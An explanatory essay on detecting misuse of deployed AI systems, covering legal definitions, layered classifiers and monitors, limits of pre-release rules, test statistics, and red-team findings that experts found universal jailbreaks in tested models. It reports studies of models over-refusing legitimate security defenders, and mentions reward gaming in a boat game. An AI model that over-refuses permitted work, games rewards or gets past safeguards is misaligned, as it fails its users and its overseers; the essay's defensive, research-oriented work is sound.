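# Detecting misuse of deployed AI systems, and why rules set before release are not enough

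## Intended use, misuse and the parts of a deployed AI service

Misuse detection means finding out that someone is using a deployed AI system for a purpose its makers did not intend or have forbidden. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. A company that releases such a system states what it is for, writes rules of use, trains the model to refuse some requests and tests the result. After release, most people use the system roughly as the company expected, but a few attempt fraud or break-ins, and others rely on it for things it cannot safely do. The case for detection is that no company can list all of these uses beforehand, so it also needs a way to discover what happens after release. The terms used to judge that case come partly from law and partly from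 computer security.

### Purpose and misuse in law

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as a product with a purpose, much as product-safety law treats a machine. The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the Act's definitions. A system's *intended purpose* is the use that its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of that use. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The instructions for use, technical documentation and sales material are all evidence of what the provider intends. If a firm's manual describes a homework helper but its advertisements promise medical advice, the firm would seem, on this wording, to have widened the system's intended purpose.

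*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition does not require bad intent, so a clerk who relies on a translation tool for court papers, against the tool's instructions, is misusing it even if he means no harm. Article 3 has no term for misuse that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. From here on, *misuse* means any use outside the intended purpose or against the provider's rules, whether malicious or careless, and whether or not anyone foresaw it.

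These definitions work best for a narrow product, such as a system that grades melons, because it has one purpose and departures from it are easy to recognise. But the Act defines a general-purpose AI system by its capability "to serve a variety of purposes". Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, remarked that the idea of an intended purpose is an awkward fit for such systems, and that some providers were already trying to reduce their regulatory exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies. Such an exclusion reclassifies a use as misuse but does not change what the system can do or what people will ask of it, so a long list of forbidden uses does not show that those uses are rare.

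### Misuse and malfunction

A system can do harm while working exactly as its designers meant it to. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) uses the term *misapplication risk* for the risk from "an ideal system", one without defects, that people use in a way its creators did not intend. Its example is a partly automated car whose driver treats it as fully automated and takes both hands off the wheel, or even leaves the driver's seat, while the car is moving. In a malfunction, the system fails while being used for its intended purpose. The paper's example is a self-driving car that was trained on Swedish data and cannot recognise a kangaroo when it is used in Australia.

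Malfunction and misapplication have different remedies. A provider repairs a malfunction. For misapplication, Tan and colleagues list the ability to prevent it, detect it and stop it once detected. For example, a car might slow to a halt when the driver's hands leave the wheel, though they add that people can get around such devices. They also argue that a company that relies on whistleblowers and journalists will probably miss the vast majority of misuse. This is plausible, but they offer no count, and one would be hard to get if most misuse goes undetected.

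Another common scheme sorts risks by intent. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a synthesis of the scientific evidence for policymakers, separates malicious use from malfunctions and from systemic risks to society. Inside Privacy's summary defines malicious use as intentionally using AI to cause harm, and a malfunction as a system failing or operating outside its intended parameters. The driver in the back seat fits neither description well, because he wishes nobody harm and the car has not failed. His behavior counts as misuse when the term is defined by purpose rather than by malice.

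The line between misuse and malfunction is harder to draw for an *agent*, a language model that acts in steps and calls tools such as a browser, a shell or email. An agent can do damage that no user asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published ahead of the release of a model with strong hacking abilities, treats malicious people using the model as a separate danger from the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes separate monitors for the two dangers. One monitor checks conversations for dangerous content, and another checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions.

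Some cases involve both misuse by a user and misaligned behaviour by the model. Someone who talks a model into helping with a fraud has misused it, but the model has also failed to refuse. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed its Mythos 5 model in 2026, it counted the model's cooperation with misuse as misaligned behaviour. For detection, it is useful to ask who initiated the harmful act, because the answer determines whether the provider should look for a person, as in cases of misuse, or for a defect.

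### What the provider settles before release

The *design-time specification* is everything the provider fixes before release about what the system is for and what it may do. It consists of the stated purpose, the usage rules, the refusals trained into the model, the filters around the model and the tests the system must pass. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how one company puts these together. A policy team drafts the usage policy, weighing possible physical, psychological, economic and societal harms, as well as harm to individual autonomy. Outside experts in subjects such as terrorism and child safety then try challenging prompts on the model to find weaknesses in the policy. The policy team and the people who train the model also work together on what it should decline. Before launch, the company tests whether the model follows the policy when requests clearly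 violate it, when the situation is ambiguous and over long conversations.

Tests before release can help a company decide what misuse to look for afterwards, as well as whether to release the product. While evaluating a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic concluded that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. It launched the tool anyway, with new detection methods and the option of switching it off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

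The specification can also include rules that apply only to some users. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for computer security, which it applies to accounts it has assessed as higher risk. The company wrote and trained that boundary in advance, but which accounts get it depends on what they do later. A specification like this therefore depends on someone collecting evidence about use.

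### Why the whole is a socio-technical system

A model is only one component of what people use. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable adds classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. A language-model service with millions of users also involves people and contracts. This makes it a *socio-technical system*, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that determine what it does in practice.

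Many people use a model through another company's product, so the developer sees that company's traffic but may not know which customer wrote what. OpenAI lets such companies attach a "safety identifier" to their traffic so that it can act against one end user without cutting off the whole application. Anthropic invites companies that build on Claude to pass along user IDs, scrambled by a one-way code to protect privacy, and asks them to consider warning, slowing down or suspending people who repeatedly break the rules. Passing the IDs is optional, so the developer's ability to tell an abusive customer from ordinary ones depends partly on whether the other company chose to send them.

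Large customers that cannot let a supplier keep their data can complicate matters further. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out an arrangement for such firms, designed with more than a hundred companies. A customer that opts in stores its activity records in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's own staff without review by Anthropic employees. The records are therefore on a cloud company's servers, and the customer's staff, such as a compliance officer at a bank, decide what the flags mean. If those staff are overworked or badly briefed, misuse can continue however good the classifier is.

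Tools add more parties, because an agent that sends email or edits files acts on systems that the model's developer neither built nor controls. This is a good reason for the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse to include interaction with other systems.

### One request on its way through a service

Suppose a user asks an assistant for two hundred emails that pose as security notices from a bank. The emails could be for fraud, or for a drill that teaches a company's own staff to be cautious. The path the request follows below combines arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for different products, and no single service works exactly this way.

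The request arrives under an identity, either an account or a reseller's user code. An *input filter* may check it before the model processes it. In one of its image products, OpenAI checks all text and images going into the generator and blocks generation if any of them violate policy.

The request then reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse some requests. It may decline or, given the story about a staff drill, comply. Users also try *bypasses*, ways of getting past a system's safeguards, which people in the field often call jailbreaks. A single bypass might defeat several layers trained on the same material, so OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers.

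A *monitor* is a separate program or model that checks how a system is used and flags or blocks what looks harmful. OpenAI scans every Astra conversation as it proceeds, in two tiers. A fast classifier first determines only whether the content concerns biological and chemical danger or computer security. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, another classifier tracks the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful output is coming, the service pauses the text on the user's screen until a second check clears or confirms the suspicion.

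Fake bank notices may fall outside both of those subjects. Anthropic has classifiers for spam and malware, among other things. Instead of blocking, it can take the milder step of steering the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words. An *output filter* may then check what the model produces. OpenAI, for example, checks each image before the user sees it.

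If the service flags a conversation, it adds the flag to the account's record. One batch of bank emails proves little, but it is stronger evidence of misuse if the same account asks for a batch for a different bank every morning. When an account passes certain thresholds for biological, chemical or computer-security risk, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer.

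OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, describes how trained reviewers read flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They may find a violation, pass the case on for more detailed review or dismiss it. In the example, a reviewer could discover at this stage that the account belongs to a firm that sells staff drills. If it belongs to a fraudster, the AI company can close it, look for the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

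A refusal or a filter prevents one answer, but the user can rephrase the request. Unless something records the attempt, the provider learns nothing from it. The provider uses monitors, records and investigators to learn about a user from requests, whether or not they were blocked. These terms are used loosely, and OpenAI calls the program that filters image inputs and outputs a "monitor". One program can both filter and monitor, and it is useful for detection when its findings reach someone who can act on them.

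### Matching known attacks and noticing odd behaviour

Computer security faced this problem decades earlier. An intrusion detection system is software that examines activity on a computer or network for signs of attack. *Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2001 guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides the methods of analysis into two types.

In the guide, "misuse detection" means matching activity against stored patterns of known attacks, called *signatures*. This method raises few false alarms and can identify the particular tool an attacker is using. But it finds only attacks it has signatures for, so someone must keep adding new signatures, and a narrow signature can miss even a slight variant of a known attack.

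*Anomaly detection* instead builds a profile of normal behaviour from past records, such as how many files a user opens in a day or how often a login fails, and flags departures from it. It can detect the symptoms of an attack without any knowledge of the attack's details, but it raises many false alarms because ordinary people behave erratically. NIST judged at the time that the most effective systems relied mostly on signatures, with a small amount of anomaly detection. It also noted that an anomaly that turns out to be an attack can supply the signature for next time. NIST has since replaced the document with its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), but the distinction between the two methods is still in general use.

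Of the two methods, only anomaly detection is designed to detect new kinds of misuse. It flags unusual traffic, so it will miss a new kind of misuse that resembles ordinary traffic, and it will also flag plenty of innocent traffic.

AI providers use both methods. Anthropic compares uploaded images with a database of known child sexual abuse material, which is signature matching. It also looks for departures from typical use, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, which is anomaly detection. The classifiers that handle most of the daily detection fall between the two. A classifier for malware requests can recognise new wordings, so it generalises much better than a signature. But someone had to choose malware as a category in advance, so the classifier shares much of a signature's weakness against kinds of harm that nobody has named.

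In computer security, "misuse detection" often means signature matching alone. From here on, the term means finding misuse of an AI system by any method, including anomaly detection and human investigation.

### An imagined service

Later calculations use a hypothetical general-purpose assistant that people reach through an app and through other companies' products, and that can also work as an agent with tools. It handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are serious misuse that could do grave harm if it succeeded. For simplicity, all the others count as legitimate, although real traffic includes a good deal of minor rule-breaking. Both figures are invented round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

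The *base rate* is the share of all use that is misuse. A real provider does not know its base rate, because it can count only the misuse it finds. In an imagined service, we can set the base rate and then work out how much of the misuse a given monitor would catch.

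## Why rules written in advance leave gaps

There are four separate arguments that a provider cannot write and enforce complete rules for its AI system, and so has reason to look for misuse. First, the text of a request may not reveal its purpose. Second, nobody can write a rule for every contingency. Third, rules rest on assumptions about the system's surroundings, and those surroundings change. Fourth, people can combine permitted answers into something forbidden. These arguments are not equally strong, and the evidence for them ranges from a student competition to a theorem.

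### One question, two purposes

Someone who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart may want to remove it from a hospital's computers or to write something similar. Such knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning that it can be used for both attack and defence. In its terms for security professionals with special access, OpenAI forbids dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". The rule is clear, but it depends on the person's intent and on what the target computer's owner has authorized, so nobody can apply it just by reading the request.

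A filter that looks only at text must treat identical questions alike. If fifty people send the same question and one of them is an attacker, the filter either helps the attacker or turns away forty-nine defenders. A better text classifier cannot avoid both mistakes, so the provider has to choose between them, and it will reasonably choose differently for questions about nerve agents than for questions about passwords.

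In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse to help cybersecurity defenders. Their 2,390 prompts came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack, but none of the requests about reading logs. Every prompt had a lawful purpose, so purpose cannot explain which ones the models refused.

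The models refused 21.8% of prompts from students who said they were authorised, against 11.6% from those who did not. When the researchers removed the statement of authority, the rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues regard this as a failing of the models, which is partly right, but an attacker can also claim to be authorised, and a model that sees only text cannot check, so such a claim should carry limited weight. Their most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a security word and a claim of authority, is weak evidence, because the published rates imply that only about ten prompts had both. The three models also date from 2024, and the study had no prompts from attackers, so it cannot show how well the models would have told attackers from students.

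Providers therefore look for evidence outside the text. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, but security professionals who qualify can apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks. OpenAI has a similar scheme and explains, in a statement quoted by the news site TechRound, that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the signs that the user is trustworthy and the level of access. Vetting helps, but a vetted tester can still go beyond what a client authorised, and a thief can steal a vetted account. OpenAI says on its application page for firms, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

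### Rules as incomplete contracts

Even if the purpose of every request were clear, a provider would have to say in advance which purposes it forbids. Economists and lawyers have long studied why contracts cannot cover every case in advance, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI. The ideal in this literature is a *complete contingent contract*, which specifies what a hired person will receive for every possible action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this. Even a simple promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has unstated exceptions, because the parties do not mean it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

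Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give several reasons why contracts leave gaps. The people writing them don't think of every circumstance, and at some point they stop looking for more because finding and describing them takes effort. They also leave out terms that depend on conditions no court could verify, which is the same problem as with authorisation.

Reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training, can leave gaps. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle round the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Usage rules are a different kind of specification, but they leave gaps for the same reasons, and some users have a motive to look for those gaps.

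A provider can add a general clause forbidding any harmful use. This covers every contingency, but someone must still notice each case and decide whether it counts as harmful. Contracts often rely on later judgment too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that law and custom supply terms the parties left out. They also describe contracts that people leave incomplete on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a third party fill the gap. This second point seems the most useful for an AI provider. It makes an incomplete set of rules a sensible choice, but only if somebody examines how people use the system in the meantime.

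It is harder to say how much of the gap is unavoidable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and reported that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. A few days of careful thought may therefore have been enough to foresee some of the misuse that surprises providers. The argument from contracts gives good reason to expect that other surprises would remain, but it provides no estimate of how many.

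### Assumptions about the surroundings

A rule can also be right when someone writes it and stop working later. In 1995 the software engineers Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed monitoring whether a program still meets its requirements while it runs. Checks before release cannot guarantee that a program will meet a requirement that depends on how people and other systems behave. For example, engineers might prove that a car's controller is safe as long as the driver never presses the accelerator and the brake together. Even if the proof is correct, it does not show that the car is safe when a driver presses both.

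The assumptions behind rules for language models often go unstated. A rule written for a chatbot may depend on a person reading each answer before anything happens. That assumption stops being true when a customer connects the model to an email system, although neither the model nor the rule has changed. Ziosi and colleagues make the related point that misuse is hard to anticipate when a model's capabilities depend on the prompts, tools and other systems that people combine with it.

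Later engineers tried to build systems that check their own assumptions. In *Towards Requirements Aware Systems* (2011), Welsh, Sawyer and Bencomo described one, a sensor network that warned of river floods. Its designers had to balance battery life against the danger that floodwater would destroy some sensors and cut off the rest. They assumed that, with a flood imminent, one energy-saving way of routing messages would be too fragile. They recorded this assumption and linked it to things the network could measure. If the measurements showed that sensors rarely failed, the software marked the assumption as false, compared the options again and could switch to the energy-saving route.

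In simulation, the network typically kept working about 5% longer than it did with fixed assumptions. Welsh and colleagues called the improvement small and were unsure it justified the added complexity. A more serious limit for misuse detection is that the designers had to write the assumption down and choose the measurement that would refute it, because the software could not identify an assumption that nobody had recorded.

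AI monitors have gaps too, because a monitor is partly a set of rules written in advance. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) points out that every method of anomaly detection requires some specification of what counts as a change or an anomaly, and that an adversary may game a given set of measures. But a monitor runs after release, when people can examine real use, find out where they were wrong, and revise both the rules and the monitor.

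### Permitted parts and a forbidden whole

In a story by Isaac Asimov, several robots each do something that looks innocent, and together they poison a person. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) cite the story in *LLM Censorship* to support a general argument about filters. They define a filter by a set *P* of permitted texts. The filter passes any text in *P* and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as an apology. A *syntactic* rule defines *P* by form, for example with a list of banned words, while a *semantic* rule defines it by meaning, for example by excluding instructions for crimes. Most of the important rules in a usage policy are semantic.

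If a forbidden text can be split into parts that are each permitted, a filter that examines each answer alone will pass every part, and a user who knows how the parts fit together can assemble the text. For example, a student using a homework helper that may not write essays could ask one day for an outline, the next for a sample opening paragraph, and later for help with a conclusion. The school wants the helper to give each of these answers to some students.

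The argument depends on the user already knowing the structure and which parts to ask for. For example, a user could in principle get any text from a system that is allowed to print single letters, but only by dictating it letter by letter, which requires already having the text. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to make and easy to assemble. Glukhov and colleagues accept that one has to assess the practical risk case by case. The argument also depends on the filter seeing each request in isolation, which is why providers try to detect misuse across requests and accounts.

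The same paper has two results about single answers. One concerns programs, which language models often write. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, implies that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour falls within a permitted set, unless the set allows every program or none. So no filter can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. They add that the practical problem is also hard, citing the history of virus detection, but people still find antivirus software worth running.

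The other result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can follow any instruction about the form of its answer, and that the reader may have information about how to interpret the answer that the filter lacks. Under these assumptions, an answer's text alone does not determine what it conveys. A rule that must treat answers alike whenever they convey the same thing to their reader can therefore only permit every text up to the length limit or none.

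This rules out a perfect filter of that kind, but it does not show how often a real one fails. It also does not apply to filters that examine the question and answer together, or to those that read a model's internal activity, as one of OpenAI's now does. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where people routinely manage unsolvable problems by controlling access and monitoring users. That seems right, although the theorems show only that filters leave some misuse for these other measures to address.

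### The case for restriction by design

All four arguments concern a system that can do a great deal and a set of rules that forbids part of it. An engineer can instead list what is permitted and block everything else, limit the system's *privileges* (the files and tools it can use), isolate it from networks, or remove a capability from the model. Unlike a list of prohibitions, these measures can prevent harms that nobody has thought of. For example, a system that cannot send messages cannot send spam or any harmful kind of message invented later.

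Safety engineers in other industries prefer such measures. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard hierarchy, which puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users. Features built into a product tend to keep working, but guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Ziosi and colleagues also say that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation and does not reduce risk directly. An advocate of this hierarchy could fairly complain that a company with a hazardous model and excellent monitors should have made the model safer first.

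Dangerous capabilities are hard to remove from language models in practice. Developers can try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that this can leave a model robustly ignorant of complex subjects in science and engineering, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering is also expensive and error-prone. *Machine unlearning*, which tries to remove a capability after training, suppresses it in most situations, but adversarial users can bring it back. Removal therefore looks most promising for specialist knowledge that few legitimate users need.

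Restricting models also hurts defenders. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for the security company Cisco's research group, argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper people responding to attacks, while their adversaries work without such constraints. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that defenders have only a limited time to benefit from advanced AI before strong attack capabilities become widely available. If so, delaying defenders' access leaves them less of that time.

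Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, proposes making advanced security capabilities widely available in closed models and relying on monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. Saxe's reasons include that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on services that monitor and block them. That last point is a conjecture, and if skilled attackers do stay away, a provider's records will mostly cover the less skilled ones.

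### A clinic's booking desk and a general assistant

Suppose a clinic lets patients book appointments by typing ordinary sentences. A small model trained only for this task turns each sentence into a command. The patient can book, move or cancel an appointment in any of six departments, on any of the next thirty days, in any of sixteen half-hour slots, which makes 3 × 6 × 30 × 16 = 8,640 possible commands. A conventional program carries out a command only if it is one of these and concerns the logged-in patient. The program then replies with one of twenty sentences that the staff approved in advance, filling in the date and time. The model has no internet connection or other tools.

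If someone asks this system for two hundred emails in a bank's name, it replies that it cannot help, and it gives the same reply to requests nobody foresaw. Glukhov and colleagues allow for a similar exception when a provider approves all inputs and outputs beforehand. The system then works like a large lookup table, and the provider can in principle check even the combinations, though this may be very expensive and makes the system less useful. The clinic leaves its inputs open, but its model has learned nothing worth extracting.

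Some misuse is still possible within the permitted commands. A patient could book every slot. A limit of two open bookings per patient prevents this without anyone needing to know the patient's motive. Someone with a stolen password could cancel a patient's appointment, as on any booking website. The clinic needs ordinary account security, but it has little use for a monitor that looks for AI misuse.

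The same measures are much less effective for the imagined general assistant with its 10 million conversations a day. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of a hundred words. Most are gibberish, but nobody could approve the rest one by one. The provider could list permitted subjects instead, but the list would have to include business correspondence, and the fraudulent bank emails fall under that heading. Limiting privileges, for instance by making an agent ask the user before sending anything, helps when the agent exceeds its instructions but does little when the user is the fraudster. Isolation does not stop people from copying text off the screen. Making the model unable to write a convincing bank notice would also leave it hardly able to write a convincing letter of any kind.

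Partial restriction is still worthwhile here. If the assistant cannot send email in bulk, a fraudster has to find another way to send it. Restriction works best when misuse requires something that legitimate users can do without, so a system's breadth is only a rough guide to how well restriction will work. Shen and colleagues give the example of an openly available drug-discovery model that someone could use to design biochemical weapons, and they list reliable restriction to certified uses as an open problem. Such a model is far narrower than a general assistant, but its harmful use relies on much the same ability as its intended use.

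### Preventing, detecting and stopping

When restrictions leave misuse possible, the provider must detect and stop it, which is why Tan and colleagues list these tasks alongside prevention. In one of their examples, a detector could alert the provider when a customer's inputs resemble those of a prohibited application, such as judging people's character from their faces. The provider could then end the customer's access. They stress speed because a delayed response could lead to deaths.

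A little arithmetic shows how the three abilities combine, although Tan and colleagues give no formula. Suppose that design prevents a share *p* of serious attempts, that the provider detects a share *d* of the remainder, and that it stops a share *s* of those in time. Out of *N* attempts, the number that succeed is

*N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ds*).

The imagined assistant has 100 serious attempts a day. With invented values of 0.6 for *p*, 0.5 for *d* and 0.8 for *s*, 40 attempts get past the design and the provider stops 16 of them, so 24 succeed. Without detection 40 would succeed, and with detection but no prevention 60 would. If nobody acts on the flags, *s* is zero and even a perfect detector would stop no attempts. The calculation is probably too favourable, because it uses the same *d* with and without prevention. The attempts that get past a good design are likely to come from more careful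 people, who are also harder to detect.

In these terms, Tan and colleagues warn that if providers rely on whistleblowers and journalists instead of looking for misuse themselves, *d* will be very small. This is plausible because outsiders tend to learn of misuse only when it has produced a visible victim or when an insider talks. But the provider's own efforts may not be enough either, since Tan and colleagues note that platforms without access to their customers' data find it hard to tell whether those customers are using a system to cause harm.

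A specification fixed before release is not enough for a general system, because it must permit many uses whose harmful and harmless versions look the same. It is still worth making as good as possible, because monitors and reviewers don't have to find the attempts that the design prevents, and reviewers need written rules to judge flagged conversations. A provider can also test its rules and safeguards before anyone outside uses the system, although testers will mostly find the kinds of failure they think to look for.

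## What testing before release can and cannot find

A provider can test a system before release by running ordinary requests through it and counting the bad answers. It can also try *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or get past its safeguards. If either kind of test finds a fault, the provider can repair it, but a test that finds nothing is harder to interpret.

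### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose each conversation has the same unknown probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, and testers draw *n* conversations at random from the kind of use the system will get. The chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

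(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*: after *n* clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

If the imagined assistant passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At 10 million conversations a day, the service handles 10,000 in about a minute and a half, and the bound still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot distinguish that from one or two thousand. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the provider would need 30 million clean tests, equal to three days of traffic, and a person or program would have to judge every answer correctly.

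A random sample also contains very little misuse. On the imagined service, serious misuse makes up one conversation in 100,000, so a sample of 10,000 would include none about nine times out of ten. Testers therefore write hostile requests themselves. If they try 10,000 and none gets through, the upper bound on the success rate is 3 in 10,000 hostile attempts, or at most about one success a month at 100 attempts a day. That bound would hold for real attacks only if attackers drew their requests at random from the same pool as the testers.

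### When attackers choose the inputs

Attackers look for requests that work and keep using them. Suppose one in a billion phrasings of a request gets past the safeguards. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but anyone who finds it can use it every day and share it. The rule of three assumes that such a phrasing is as rare in use as in testing, so its upper bound on the failure rate is too low for a system under attack.

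Persistence helps an attacker even without skill. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If attempts were independent, a safeguard that stops 99% of them would have a 63% chance of failing at least once against someone who tries a hundred times. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a request that the system always refuses doesn't help, but a person who learns from each refusal may do better than 63%. It also matters whether the provider notices the attempts. In the same calculation, closing the account after 20 attempts would cut the person's chance of success to 18%, at least until they opened another account.

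### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A provider can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal nine hundred times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance of the harmful answer the request's *elicitation probability*. A tester who asks once and sees a refusal cannot tell whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Jones and colleagues estimate it by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

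They then extrapolate from the riskiest requests. The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of requests that score above *ψ*, then

ln *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*,

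which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the point where the share is one in *n*, for a deployment of *n* requests. Converting that score back into a probability gives a forecast for the riskiest request in the whole deployment.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these requests to forecast the results in much larger samples, then compared each forecast with the actual result. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a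 bell curve to all the scores.

A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a danger deserves more work, but it is a loose estimate of a failure rate. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must often have been far off, although most of the probabilities were tiny. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is likely to succeed. For example, if each of a hundred independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

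The method assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They tested the method on deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but one day of requests to the imagined assistant would be 10,000 times the size of a 1,000-request test. The provider must also name the harmful behaviour before it can measure how close a request came to producing it. Jones and colleagues suggest making forecasts on live traffic as well, which would help with the first assumption because the sample would include new kinds of request as people made them.

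### How often expert testers find a bypass

The best evidence about attackers who do adapt comes from testers paid to act like them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. It looks for *universal* bypasses, which work across a range of malicious requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers had found one in every system whose safeguards they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

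Some safeguards have become much harder to bypass. The Institute compared two models released six months apart, testing both on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal bypass for the first and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison shows that much better safeguards are possible, but it covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so safeguards in general may not have improved as much.

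Other subjects had weaker defences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's results, Davies (2025) said that getting past the defences took 5 hours of effort for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to get past than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences.

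The Institute was still finding bypasses in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which the Institute reported bypasses and OpenAI tried to repair them. In every round the testers found universal bypasses for computer-security requests, often within hours, and some worked for long tasks carried out by an agent. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for universal bypasses automatically. It reduced the success rate of the best one it found from 10% to zero, but the human testers still found others.

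The testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policy, the monitoring model's reasoning and immediate feedback from the classifiers, so "within hours" probably understates the effort an outsider would need. OpenAI worked to fix those bypasses before launch, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

A different test of the same model found no universal bypass, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported running several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimating what an attacker with its tools would spend to find such a bypass. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all subjects and $24 for computer security alone, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was under $300. FAR.AI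 found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible. FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI's repairs, used a fixed set of techniques and deliberately held some attacks back. It says its result does not certify the model as secure. But a provider that had seen only the clean result could easily have concluded too much from it, because the result depends as much on the testers' methods and access as on the model.

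### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

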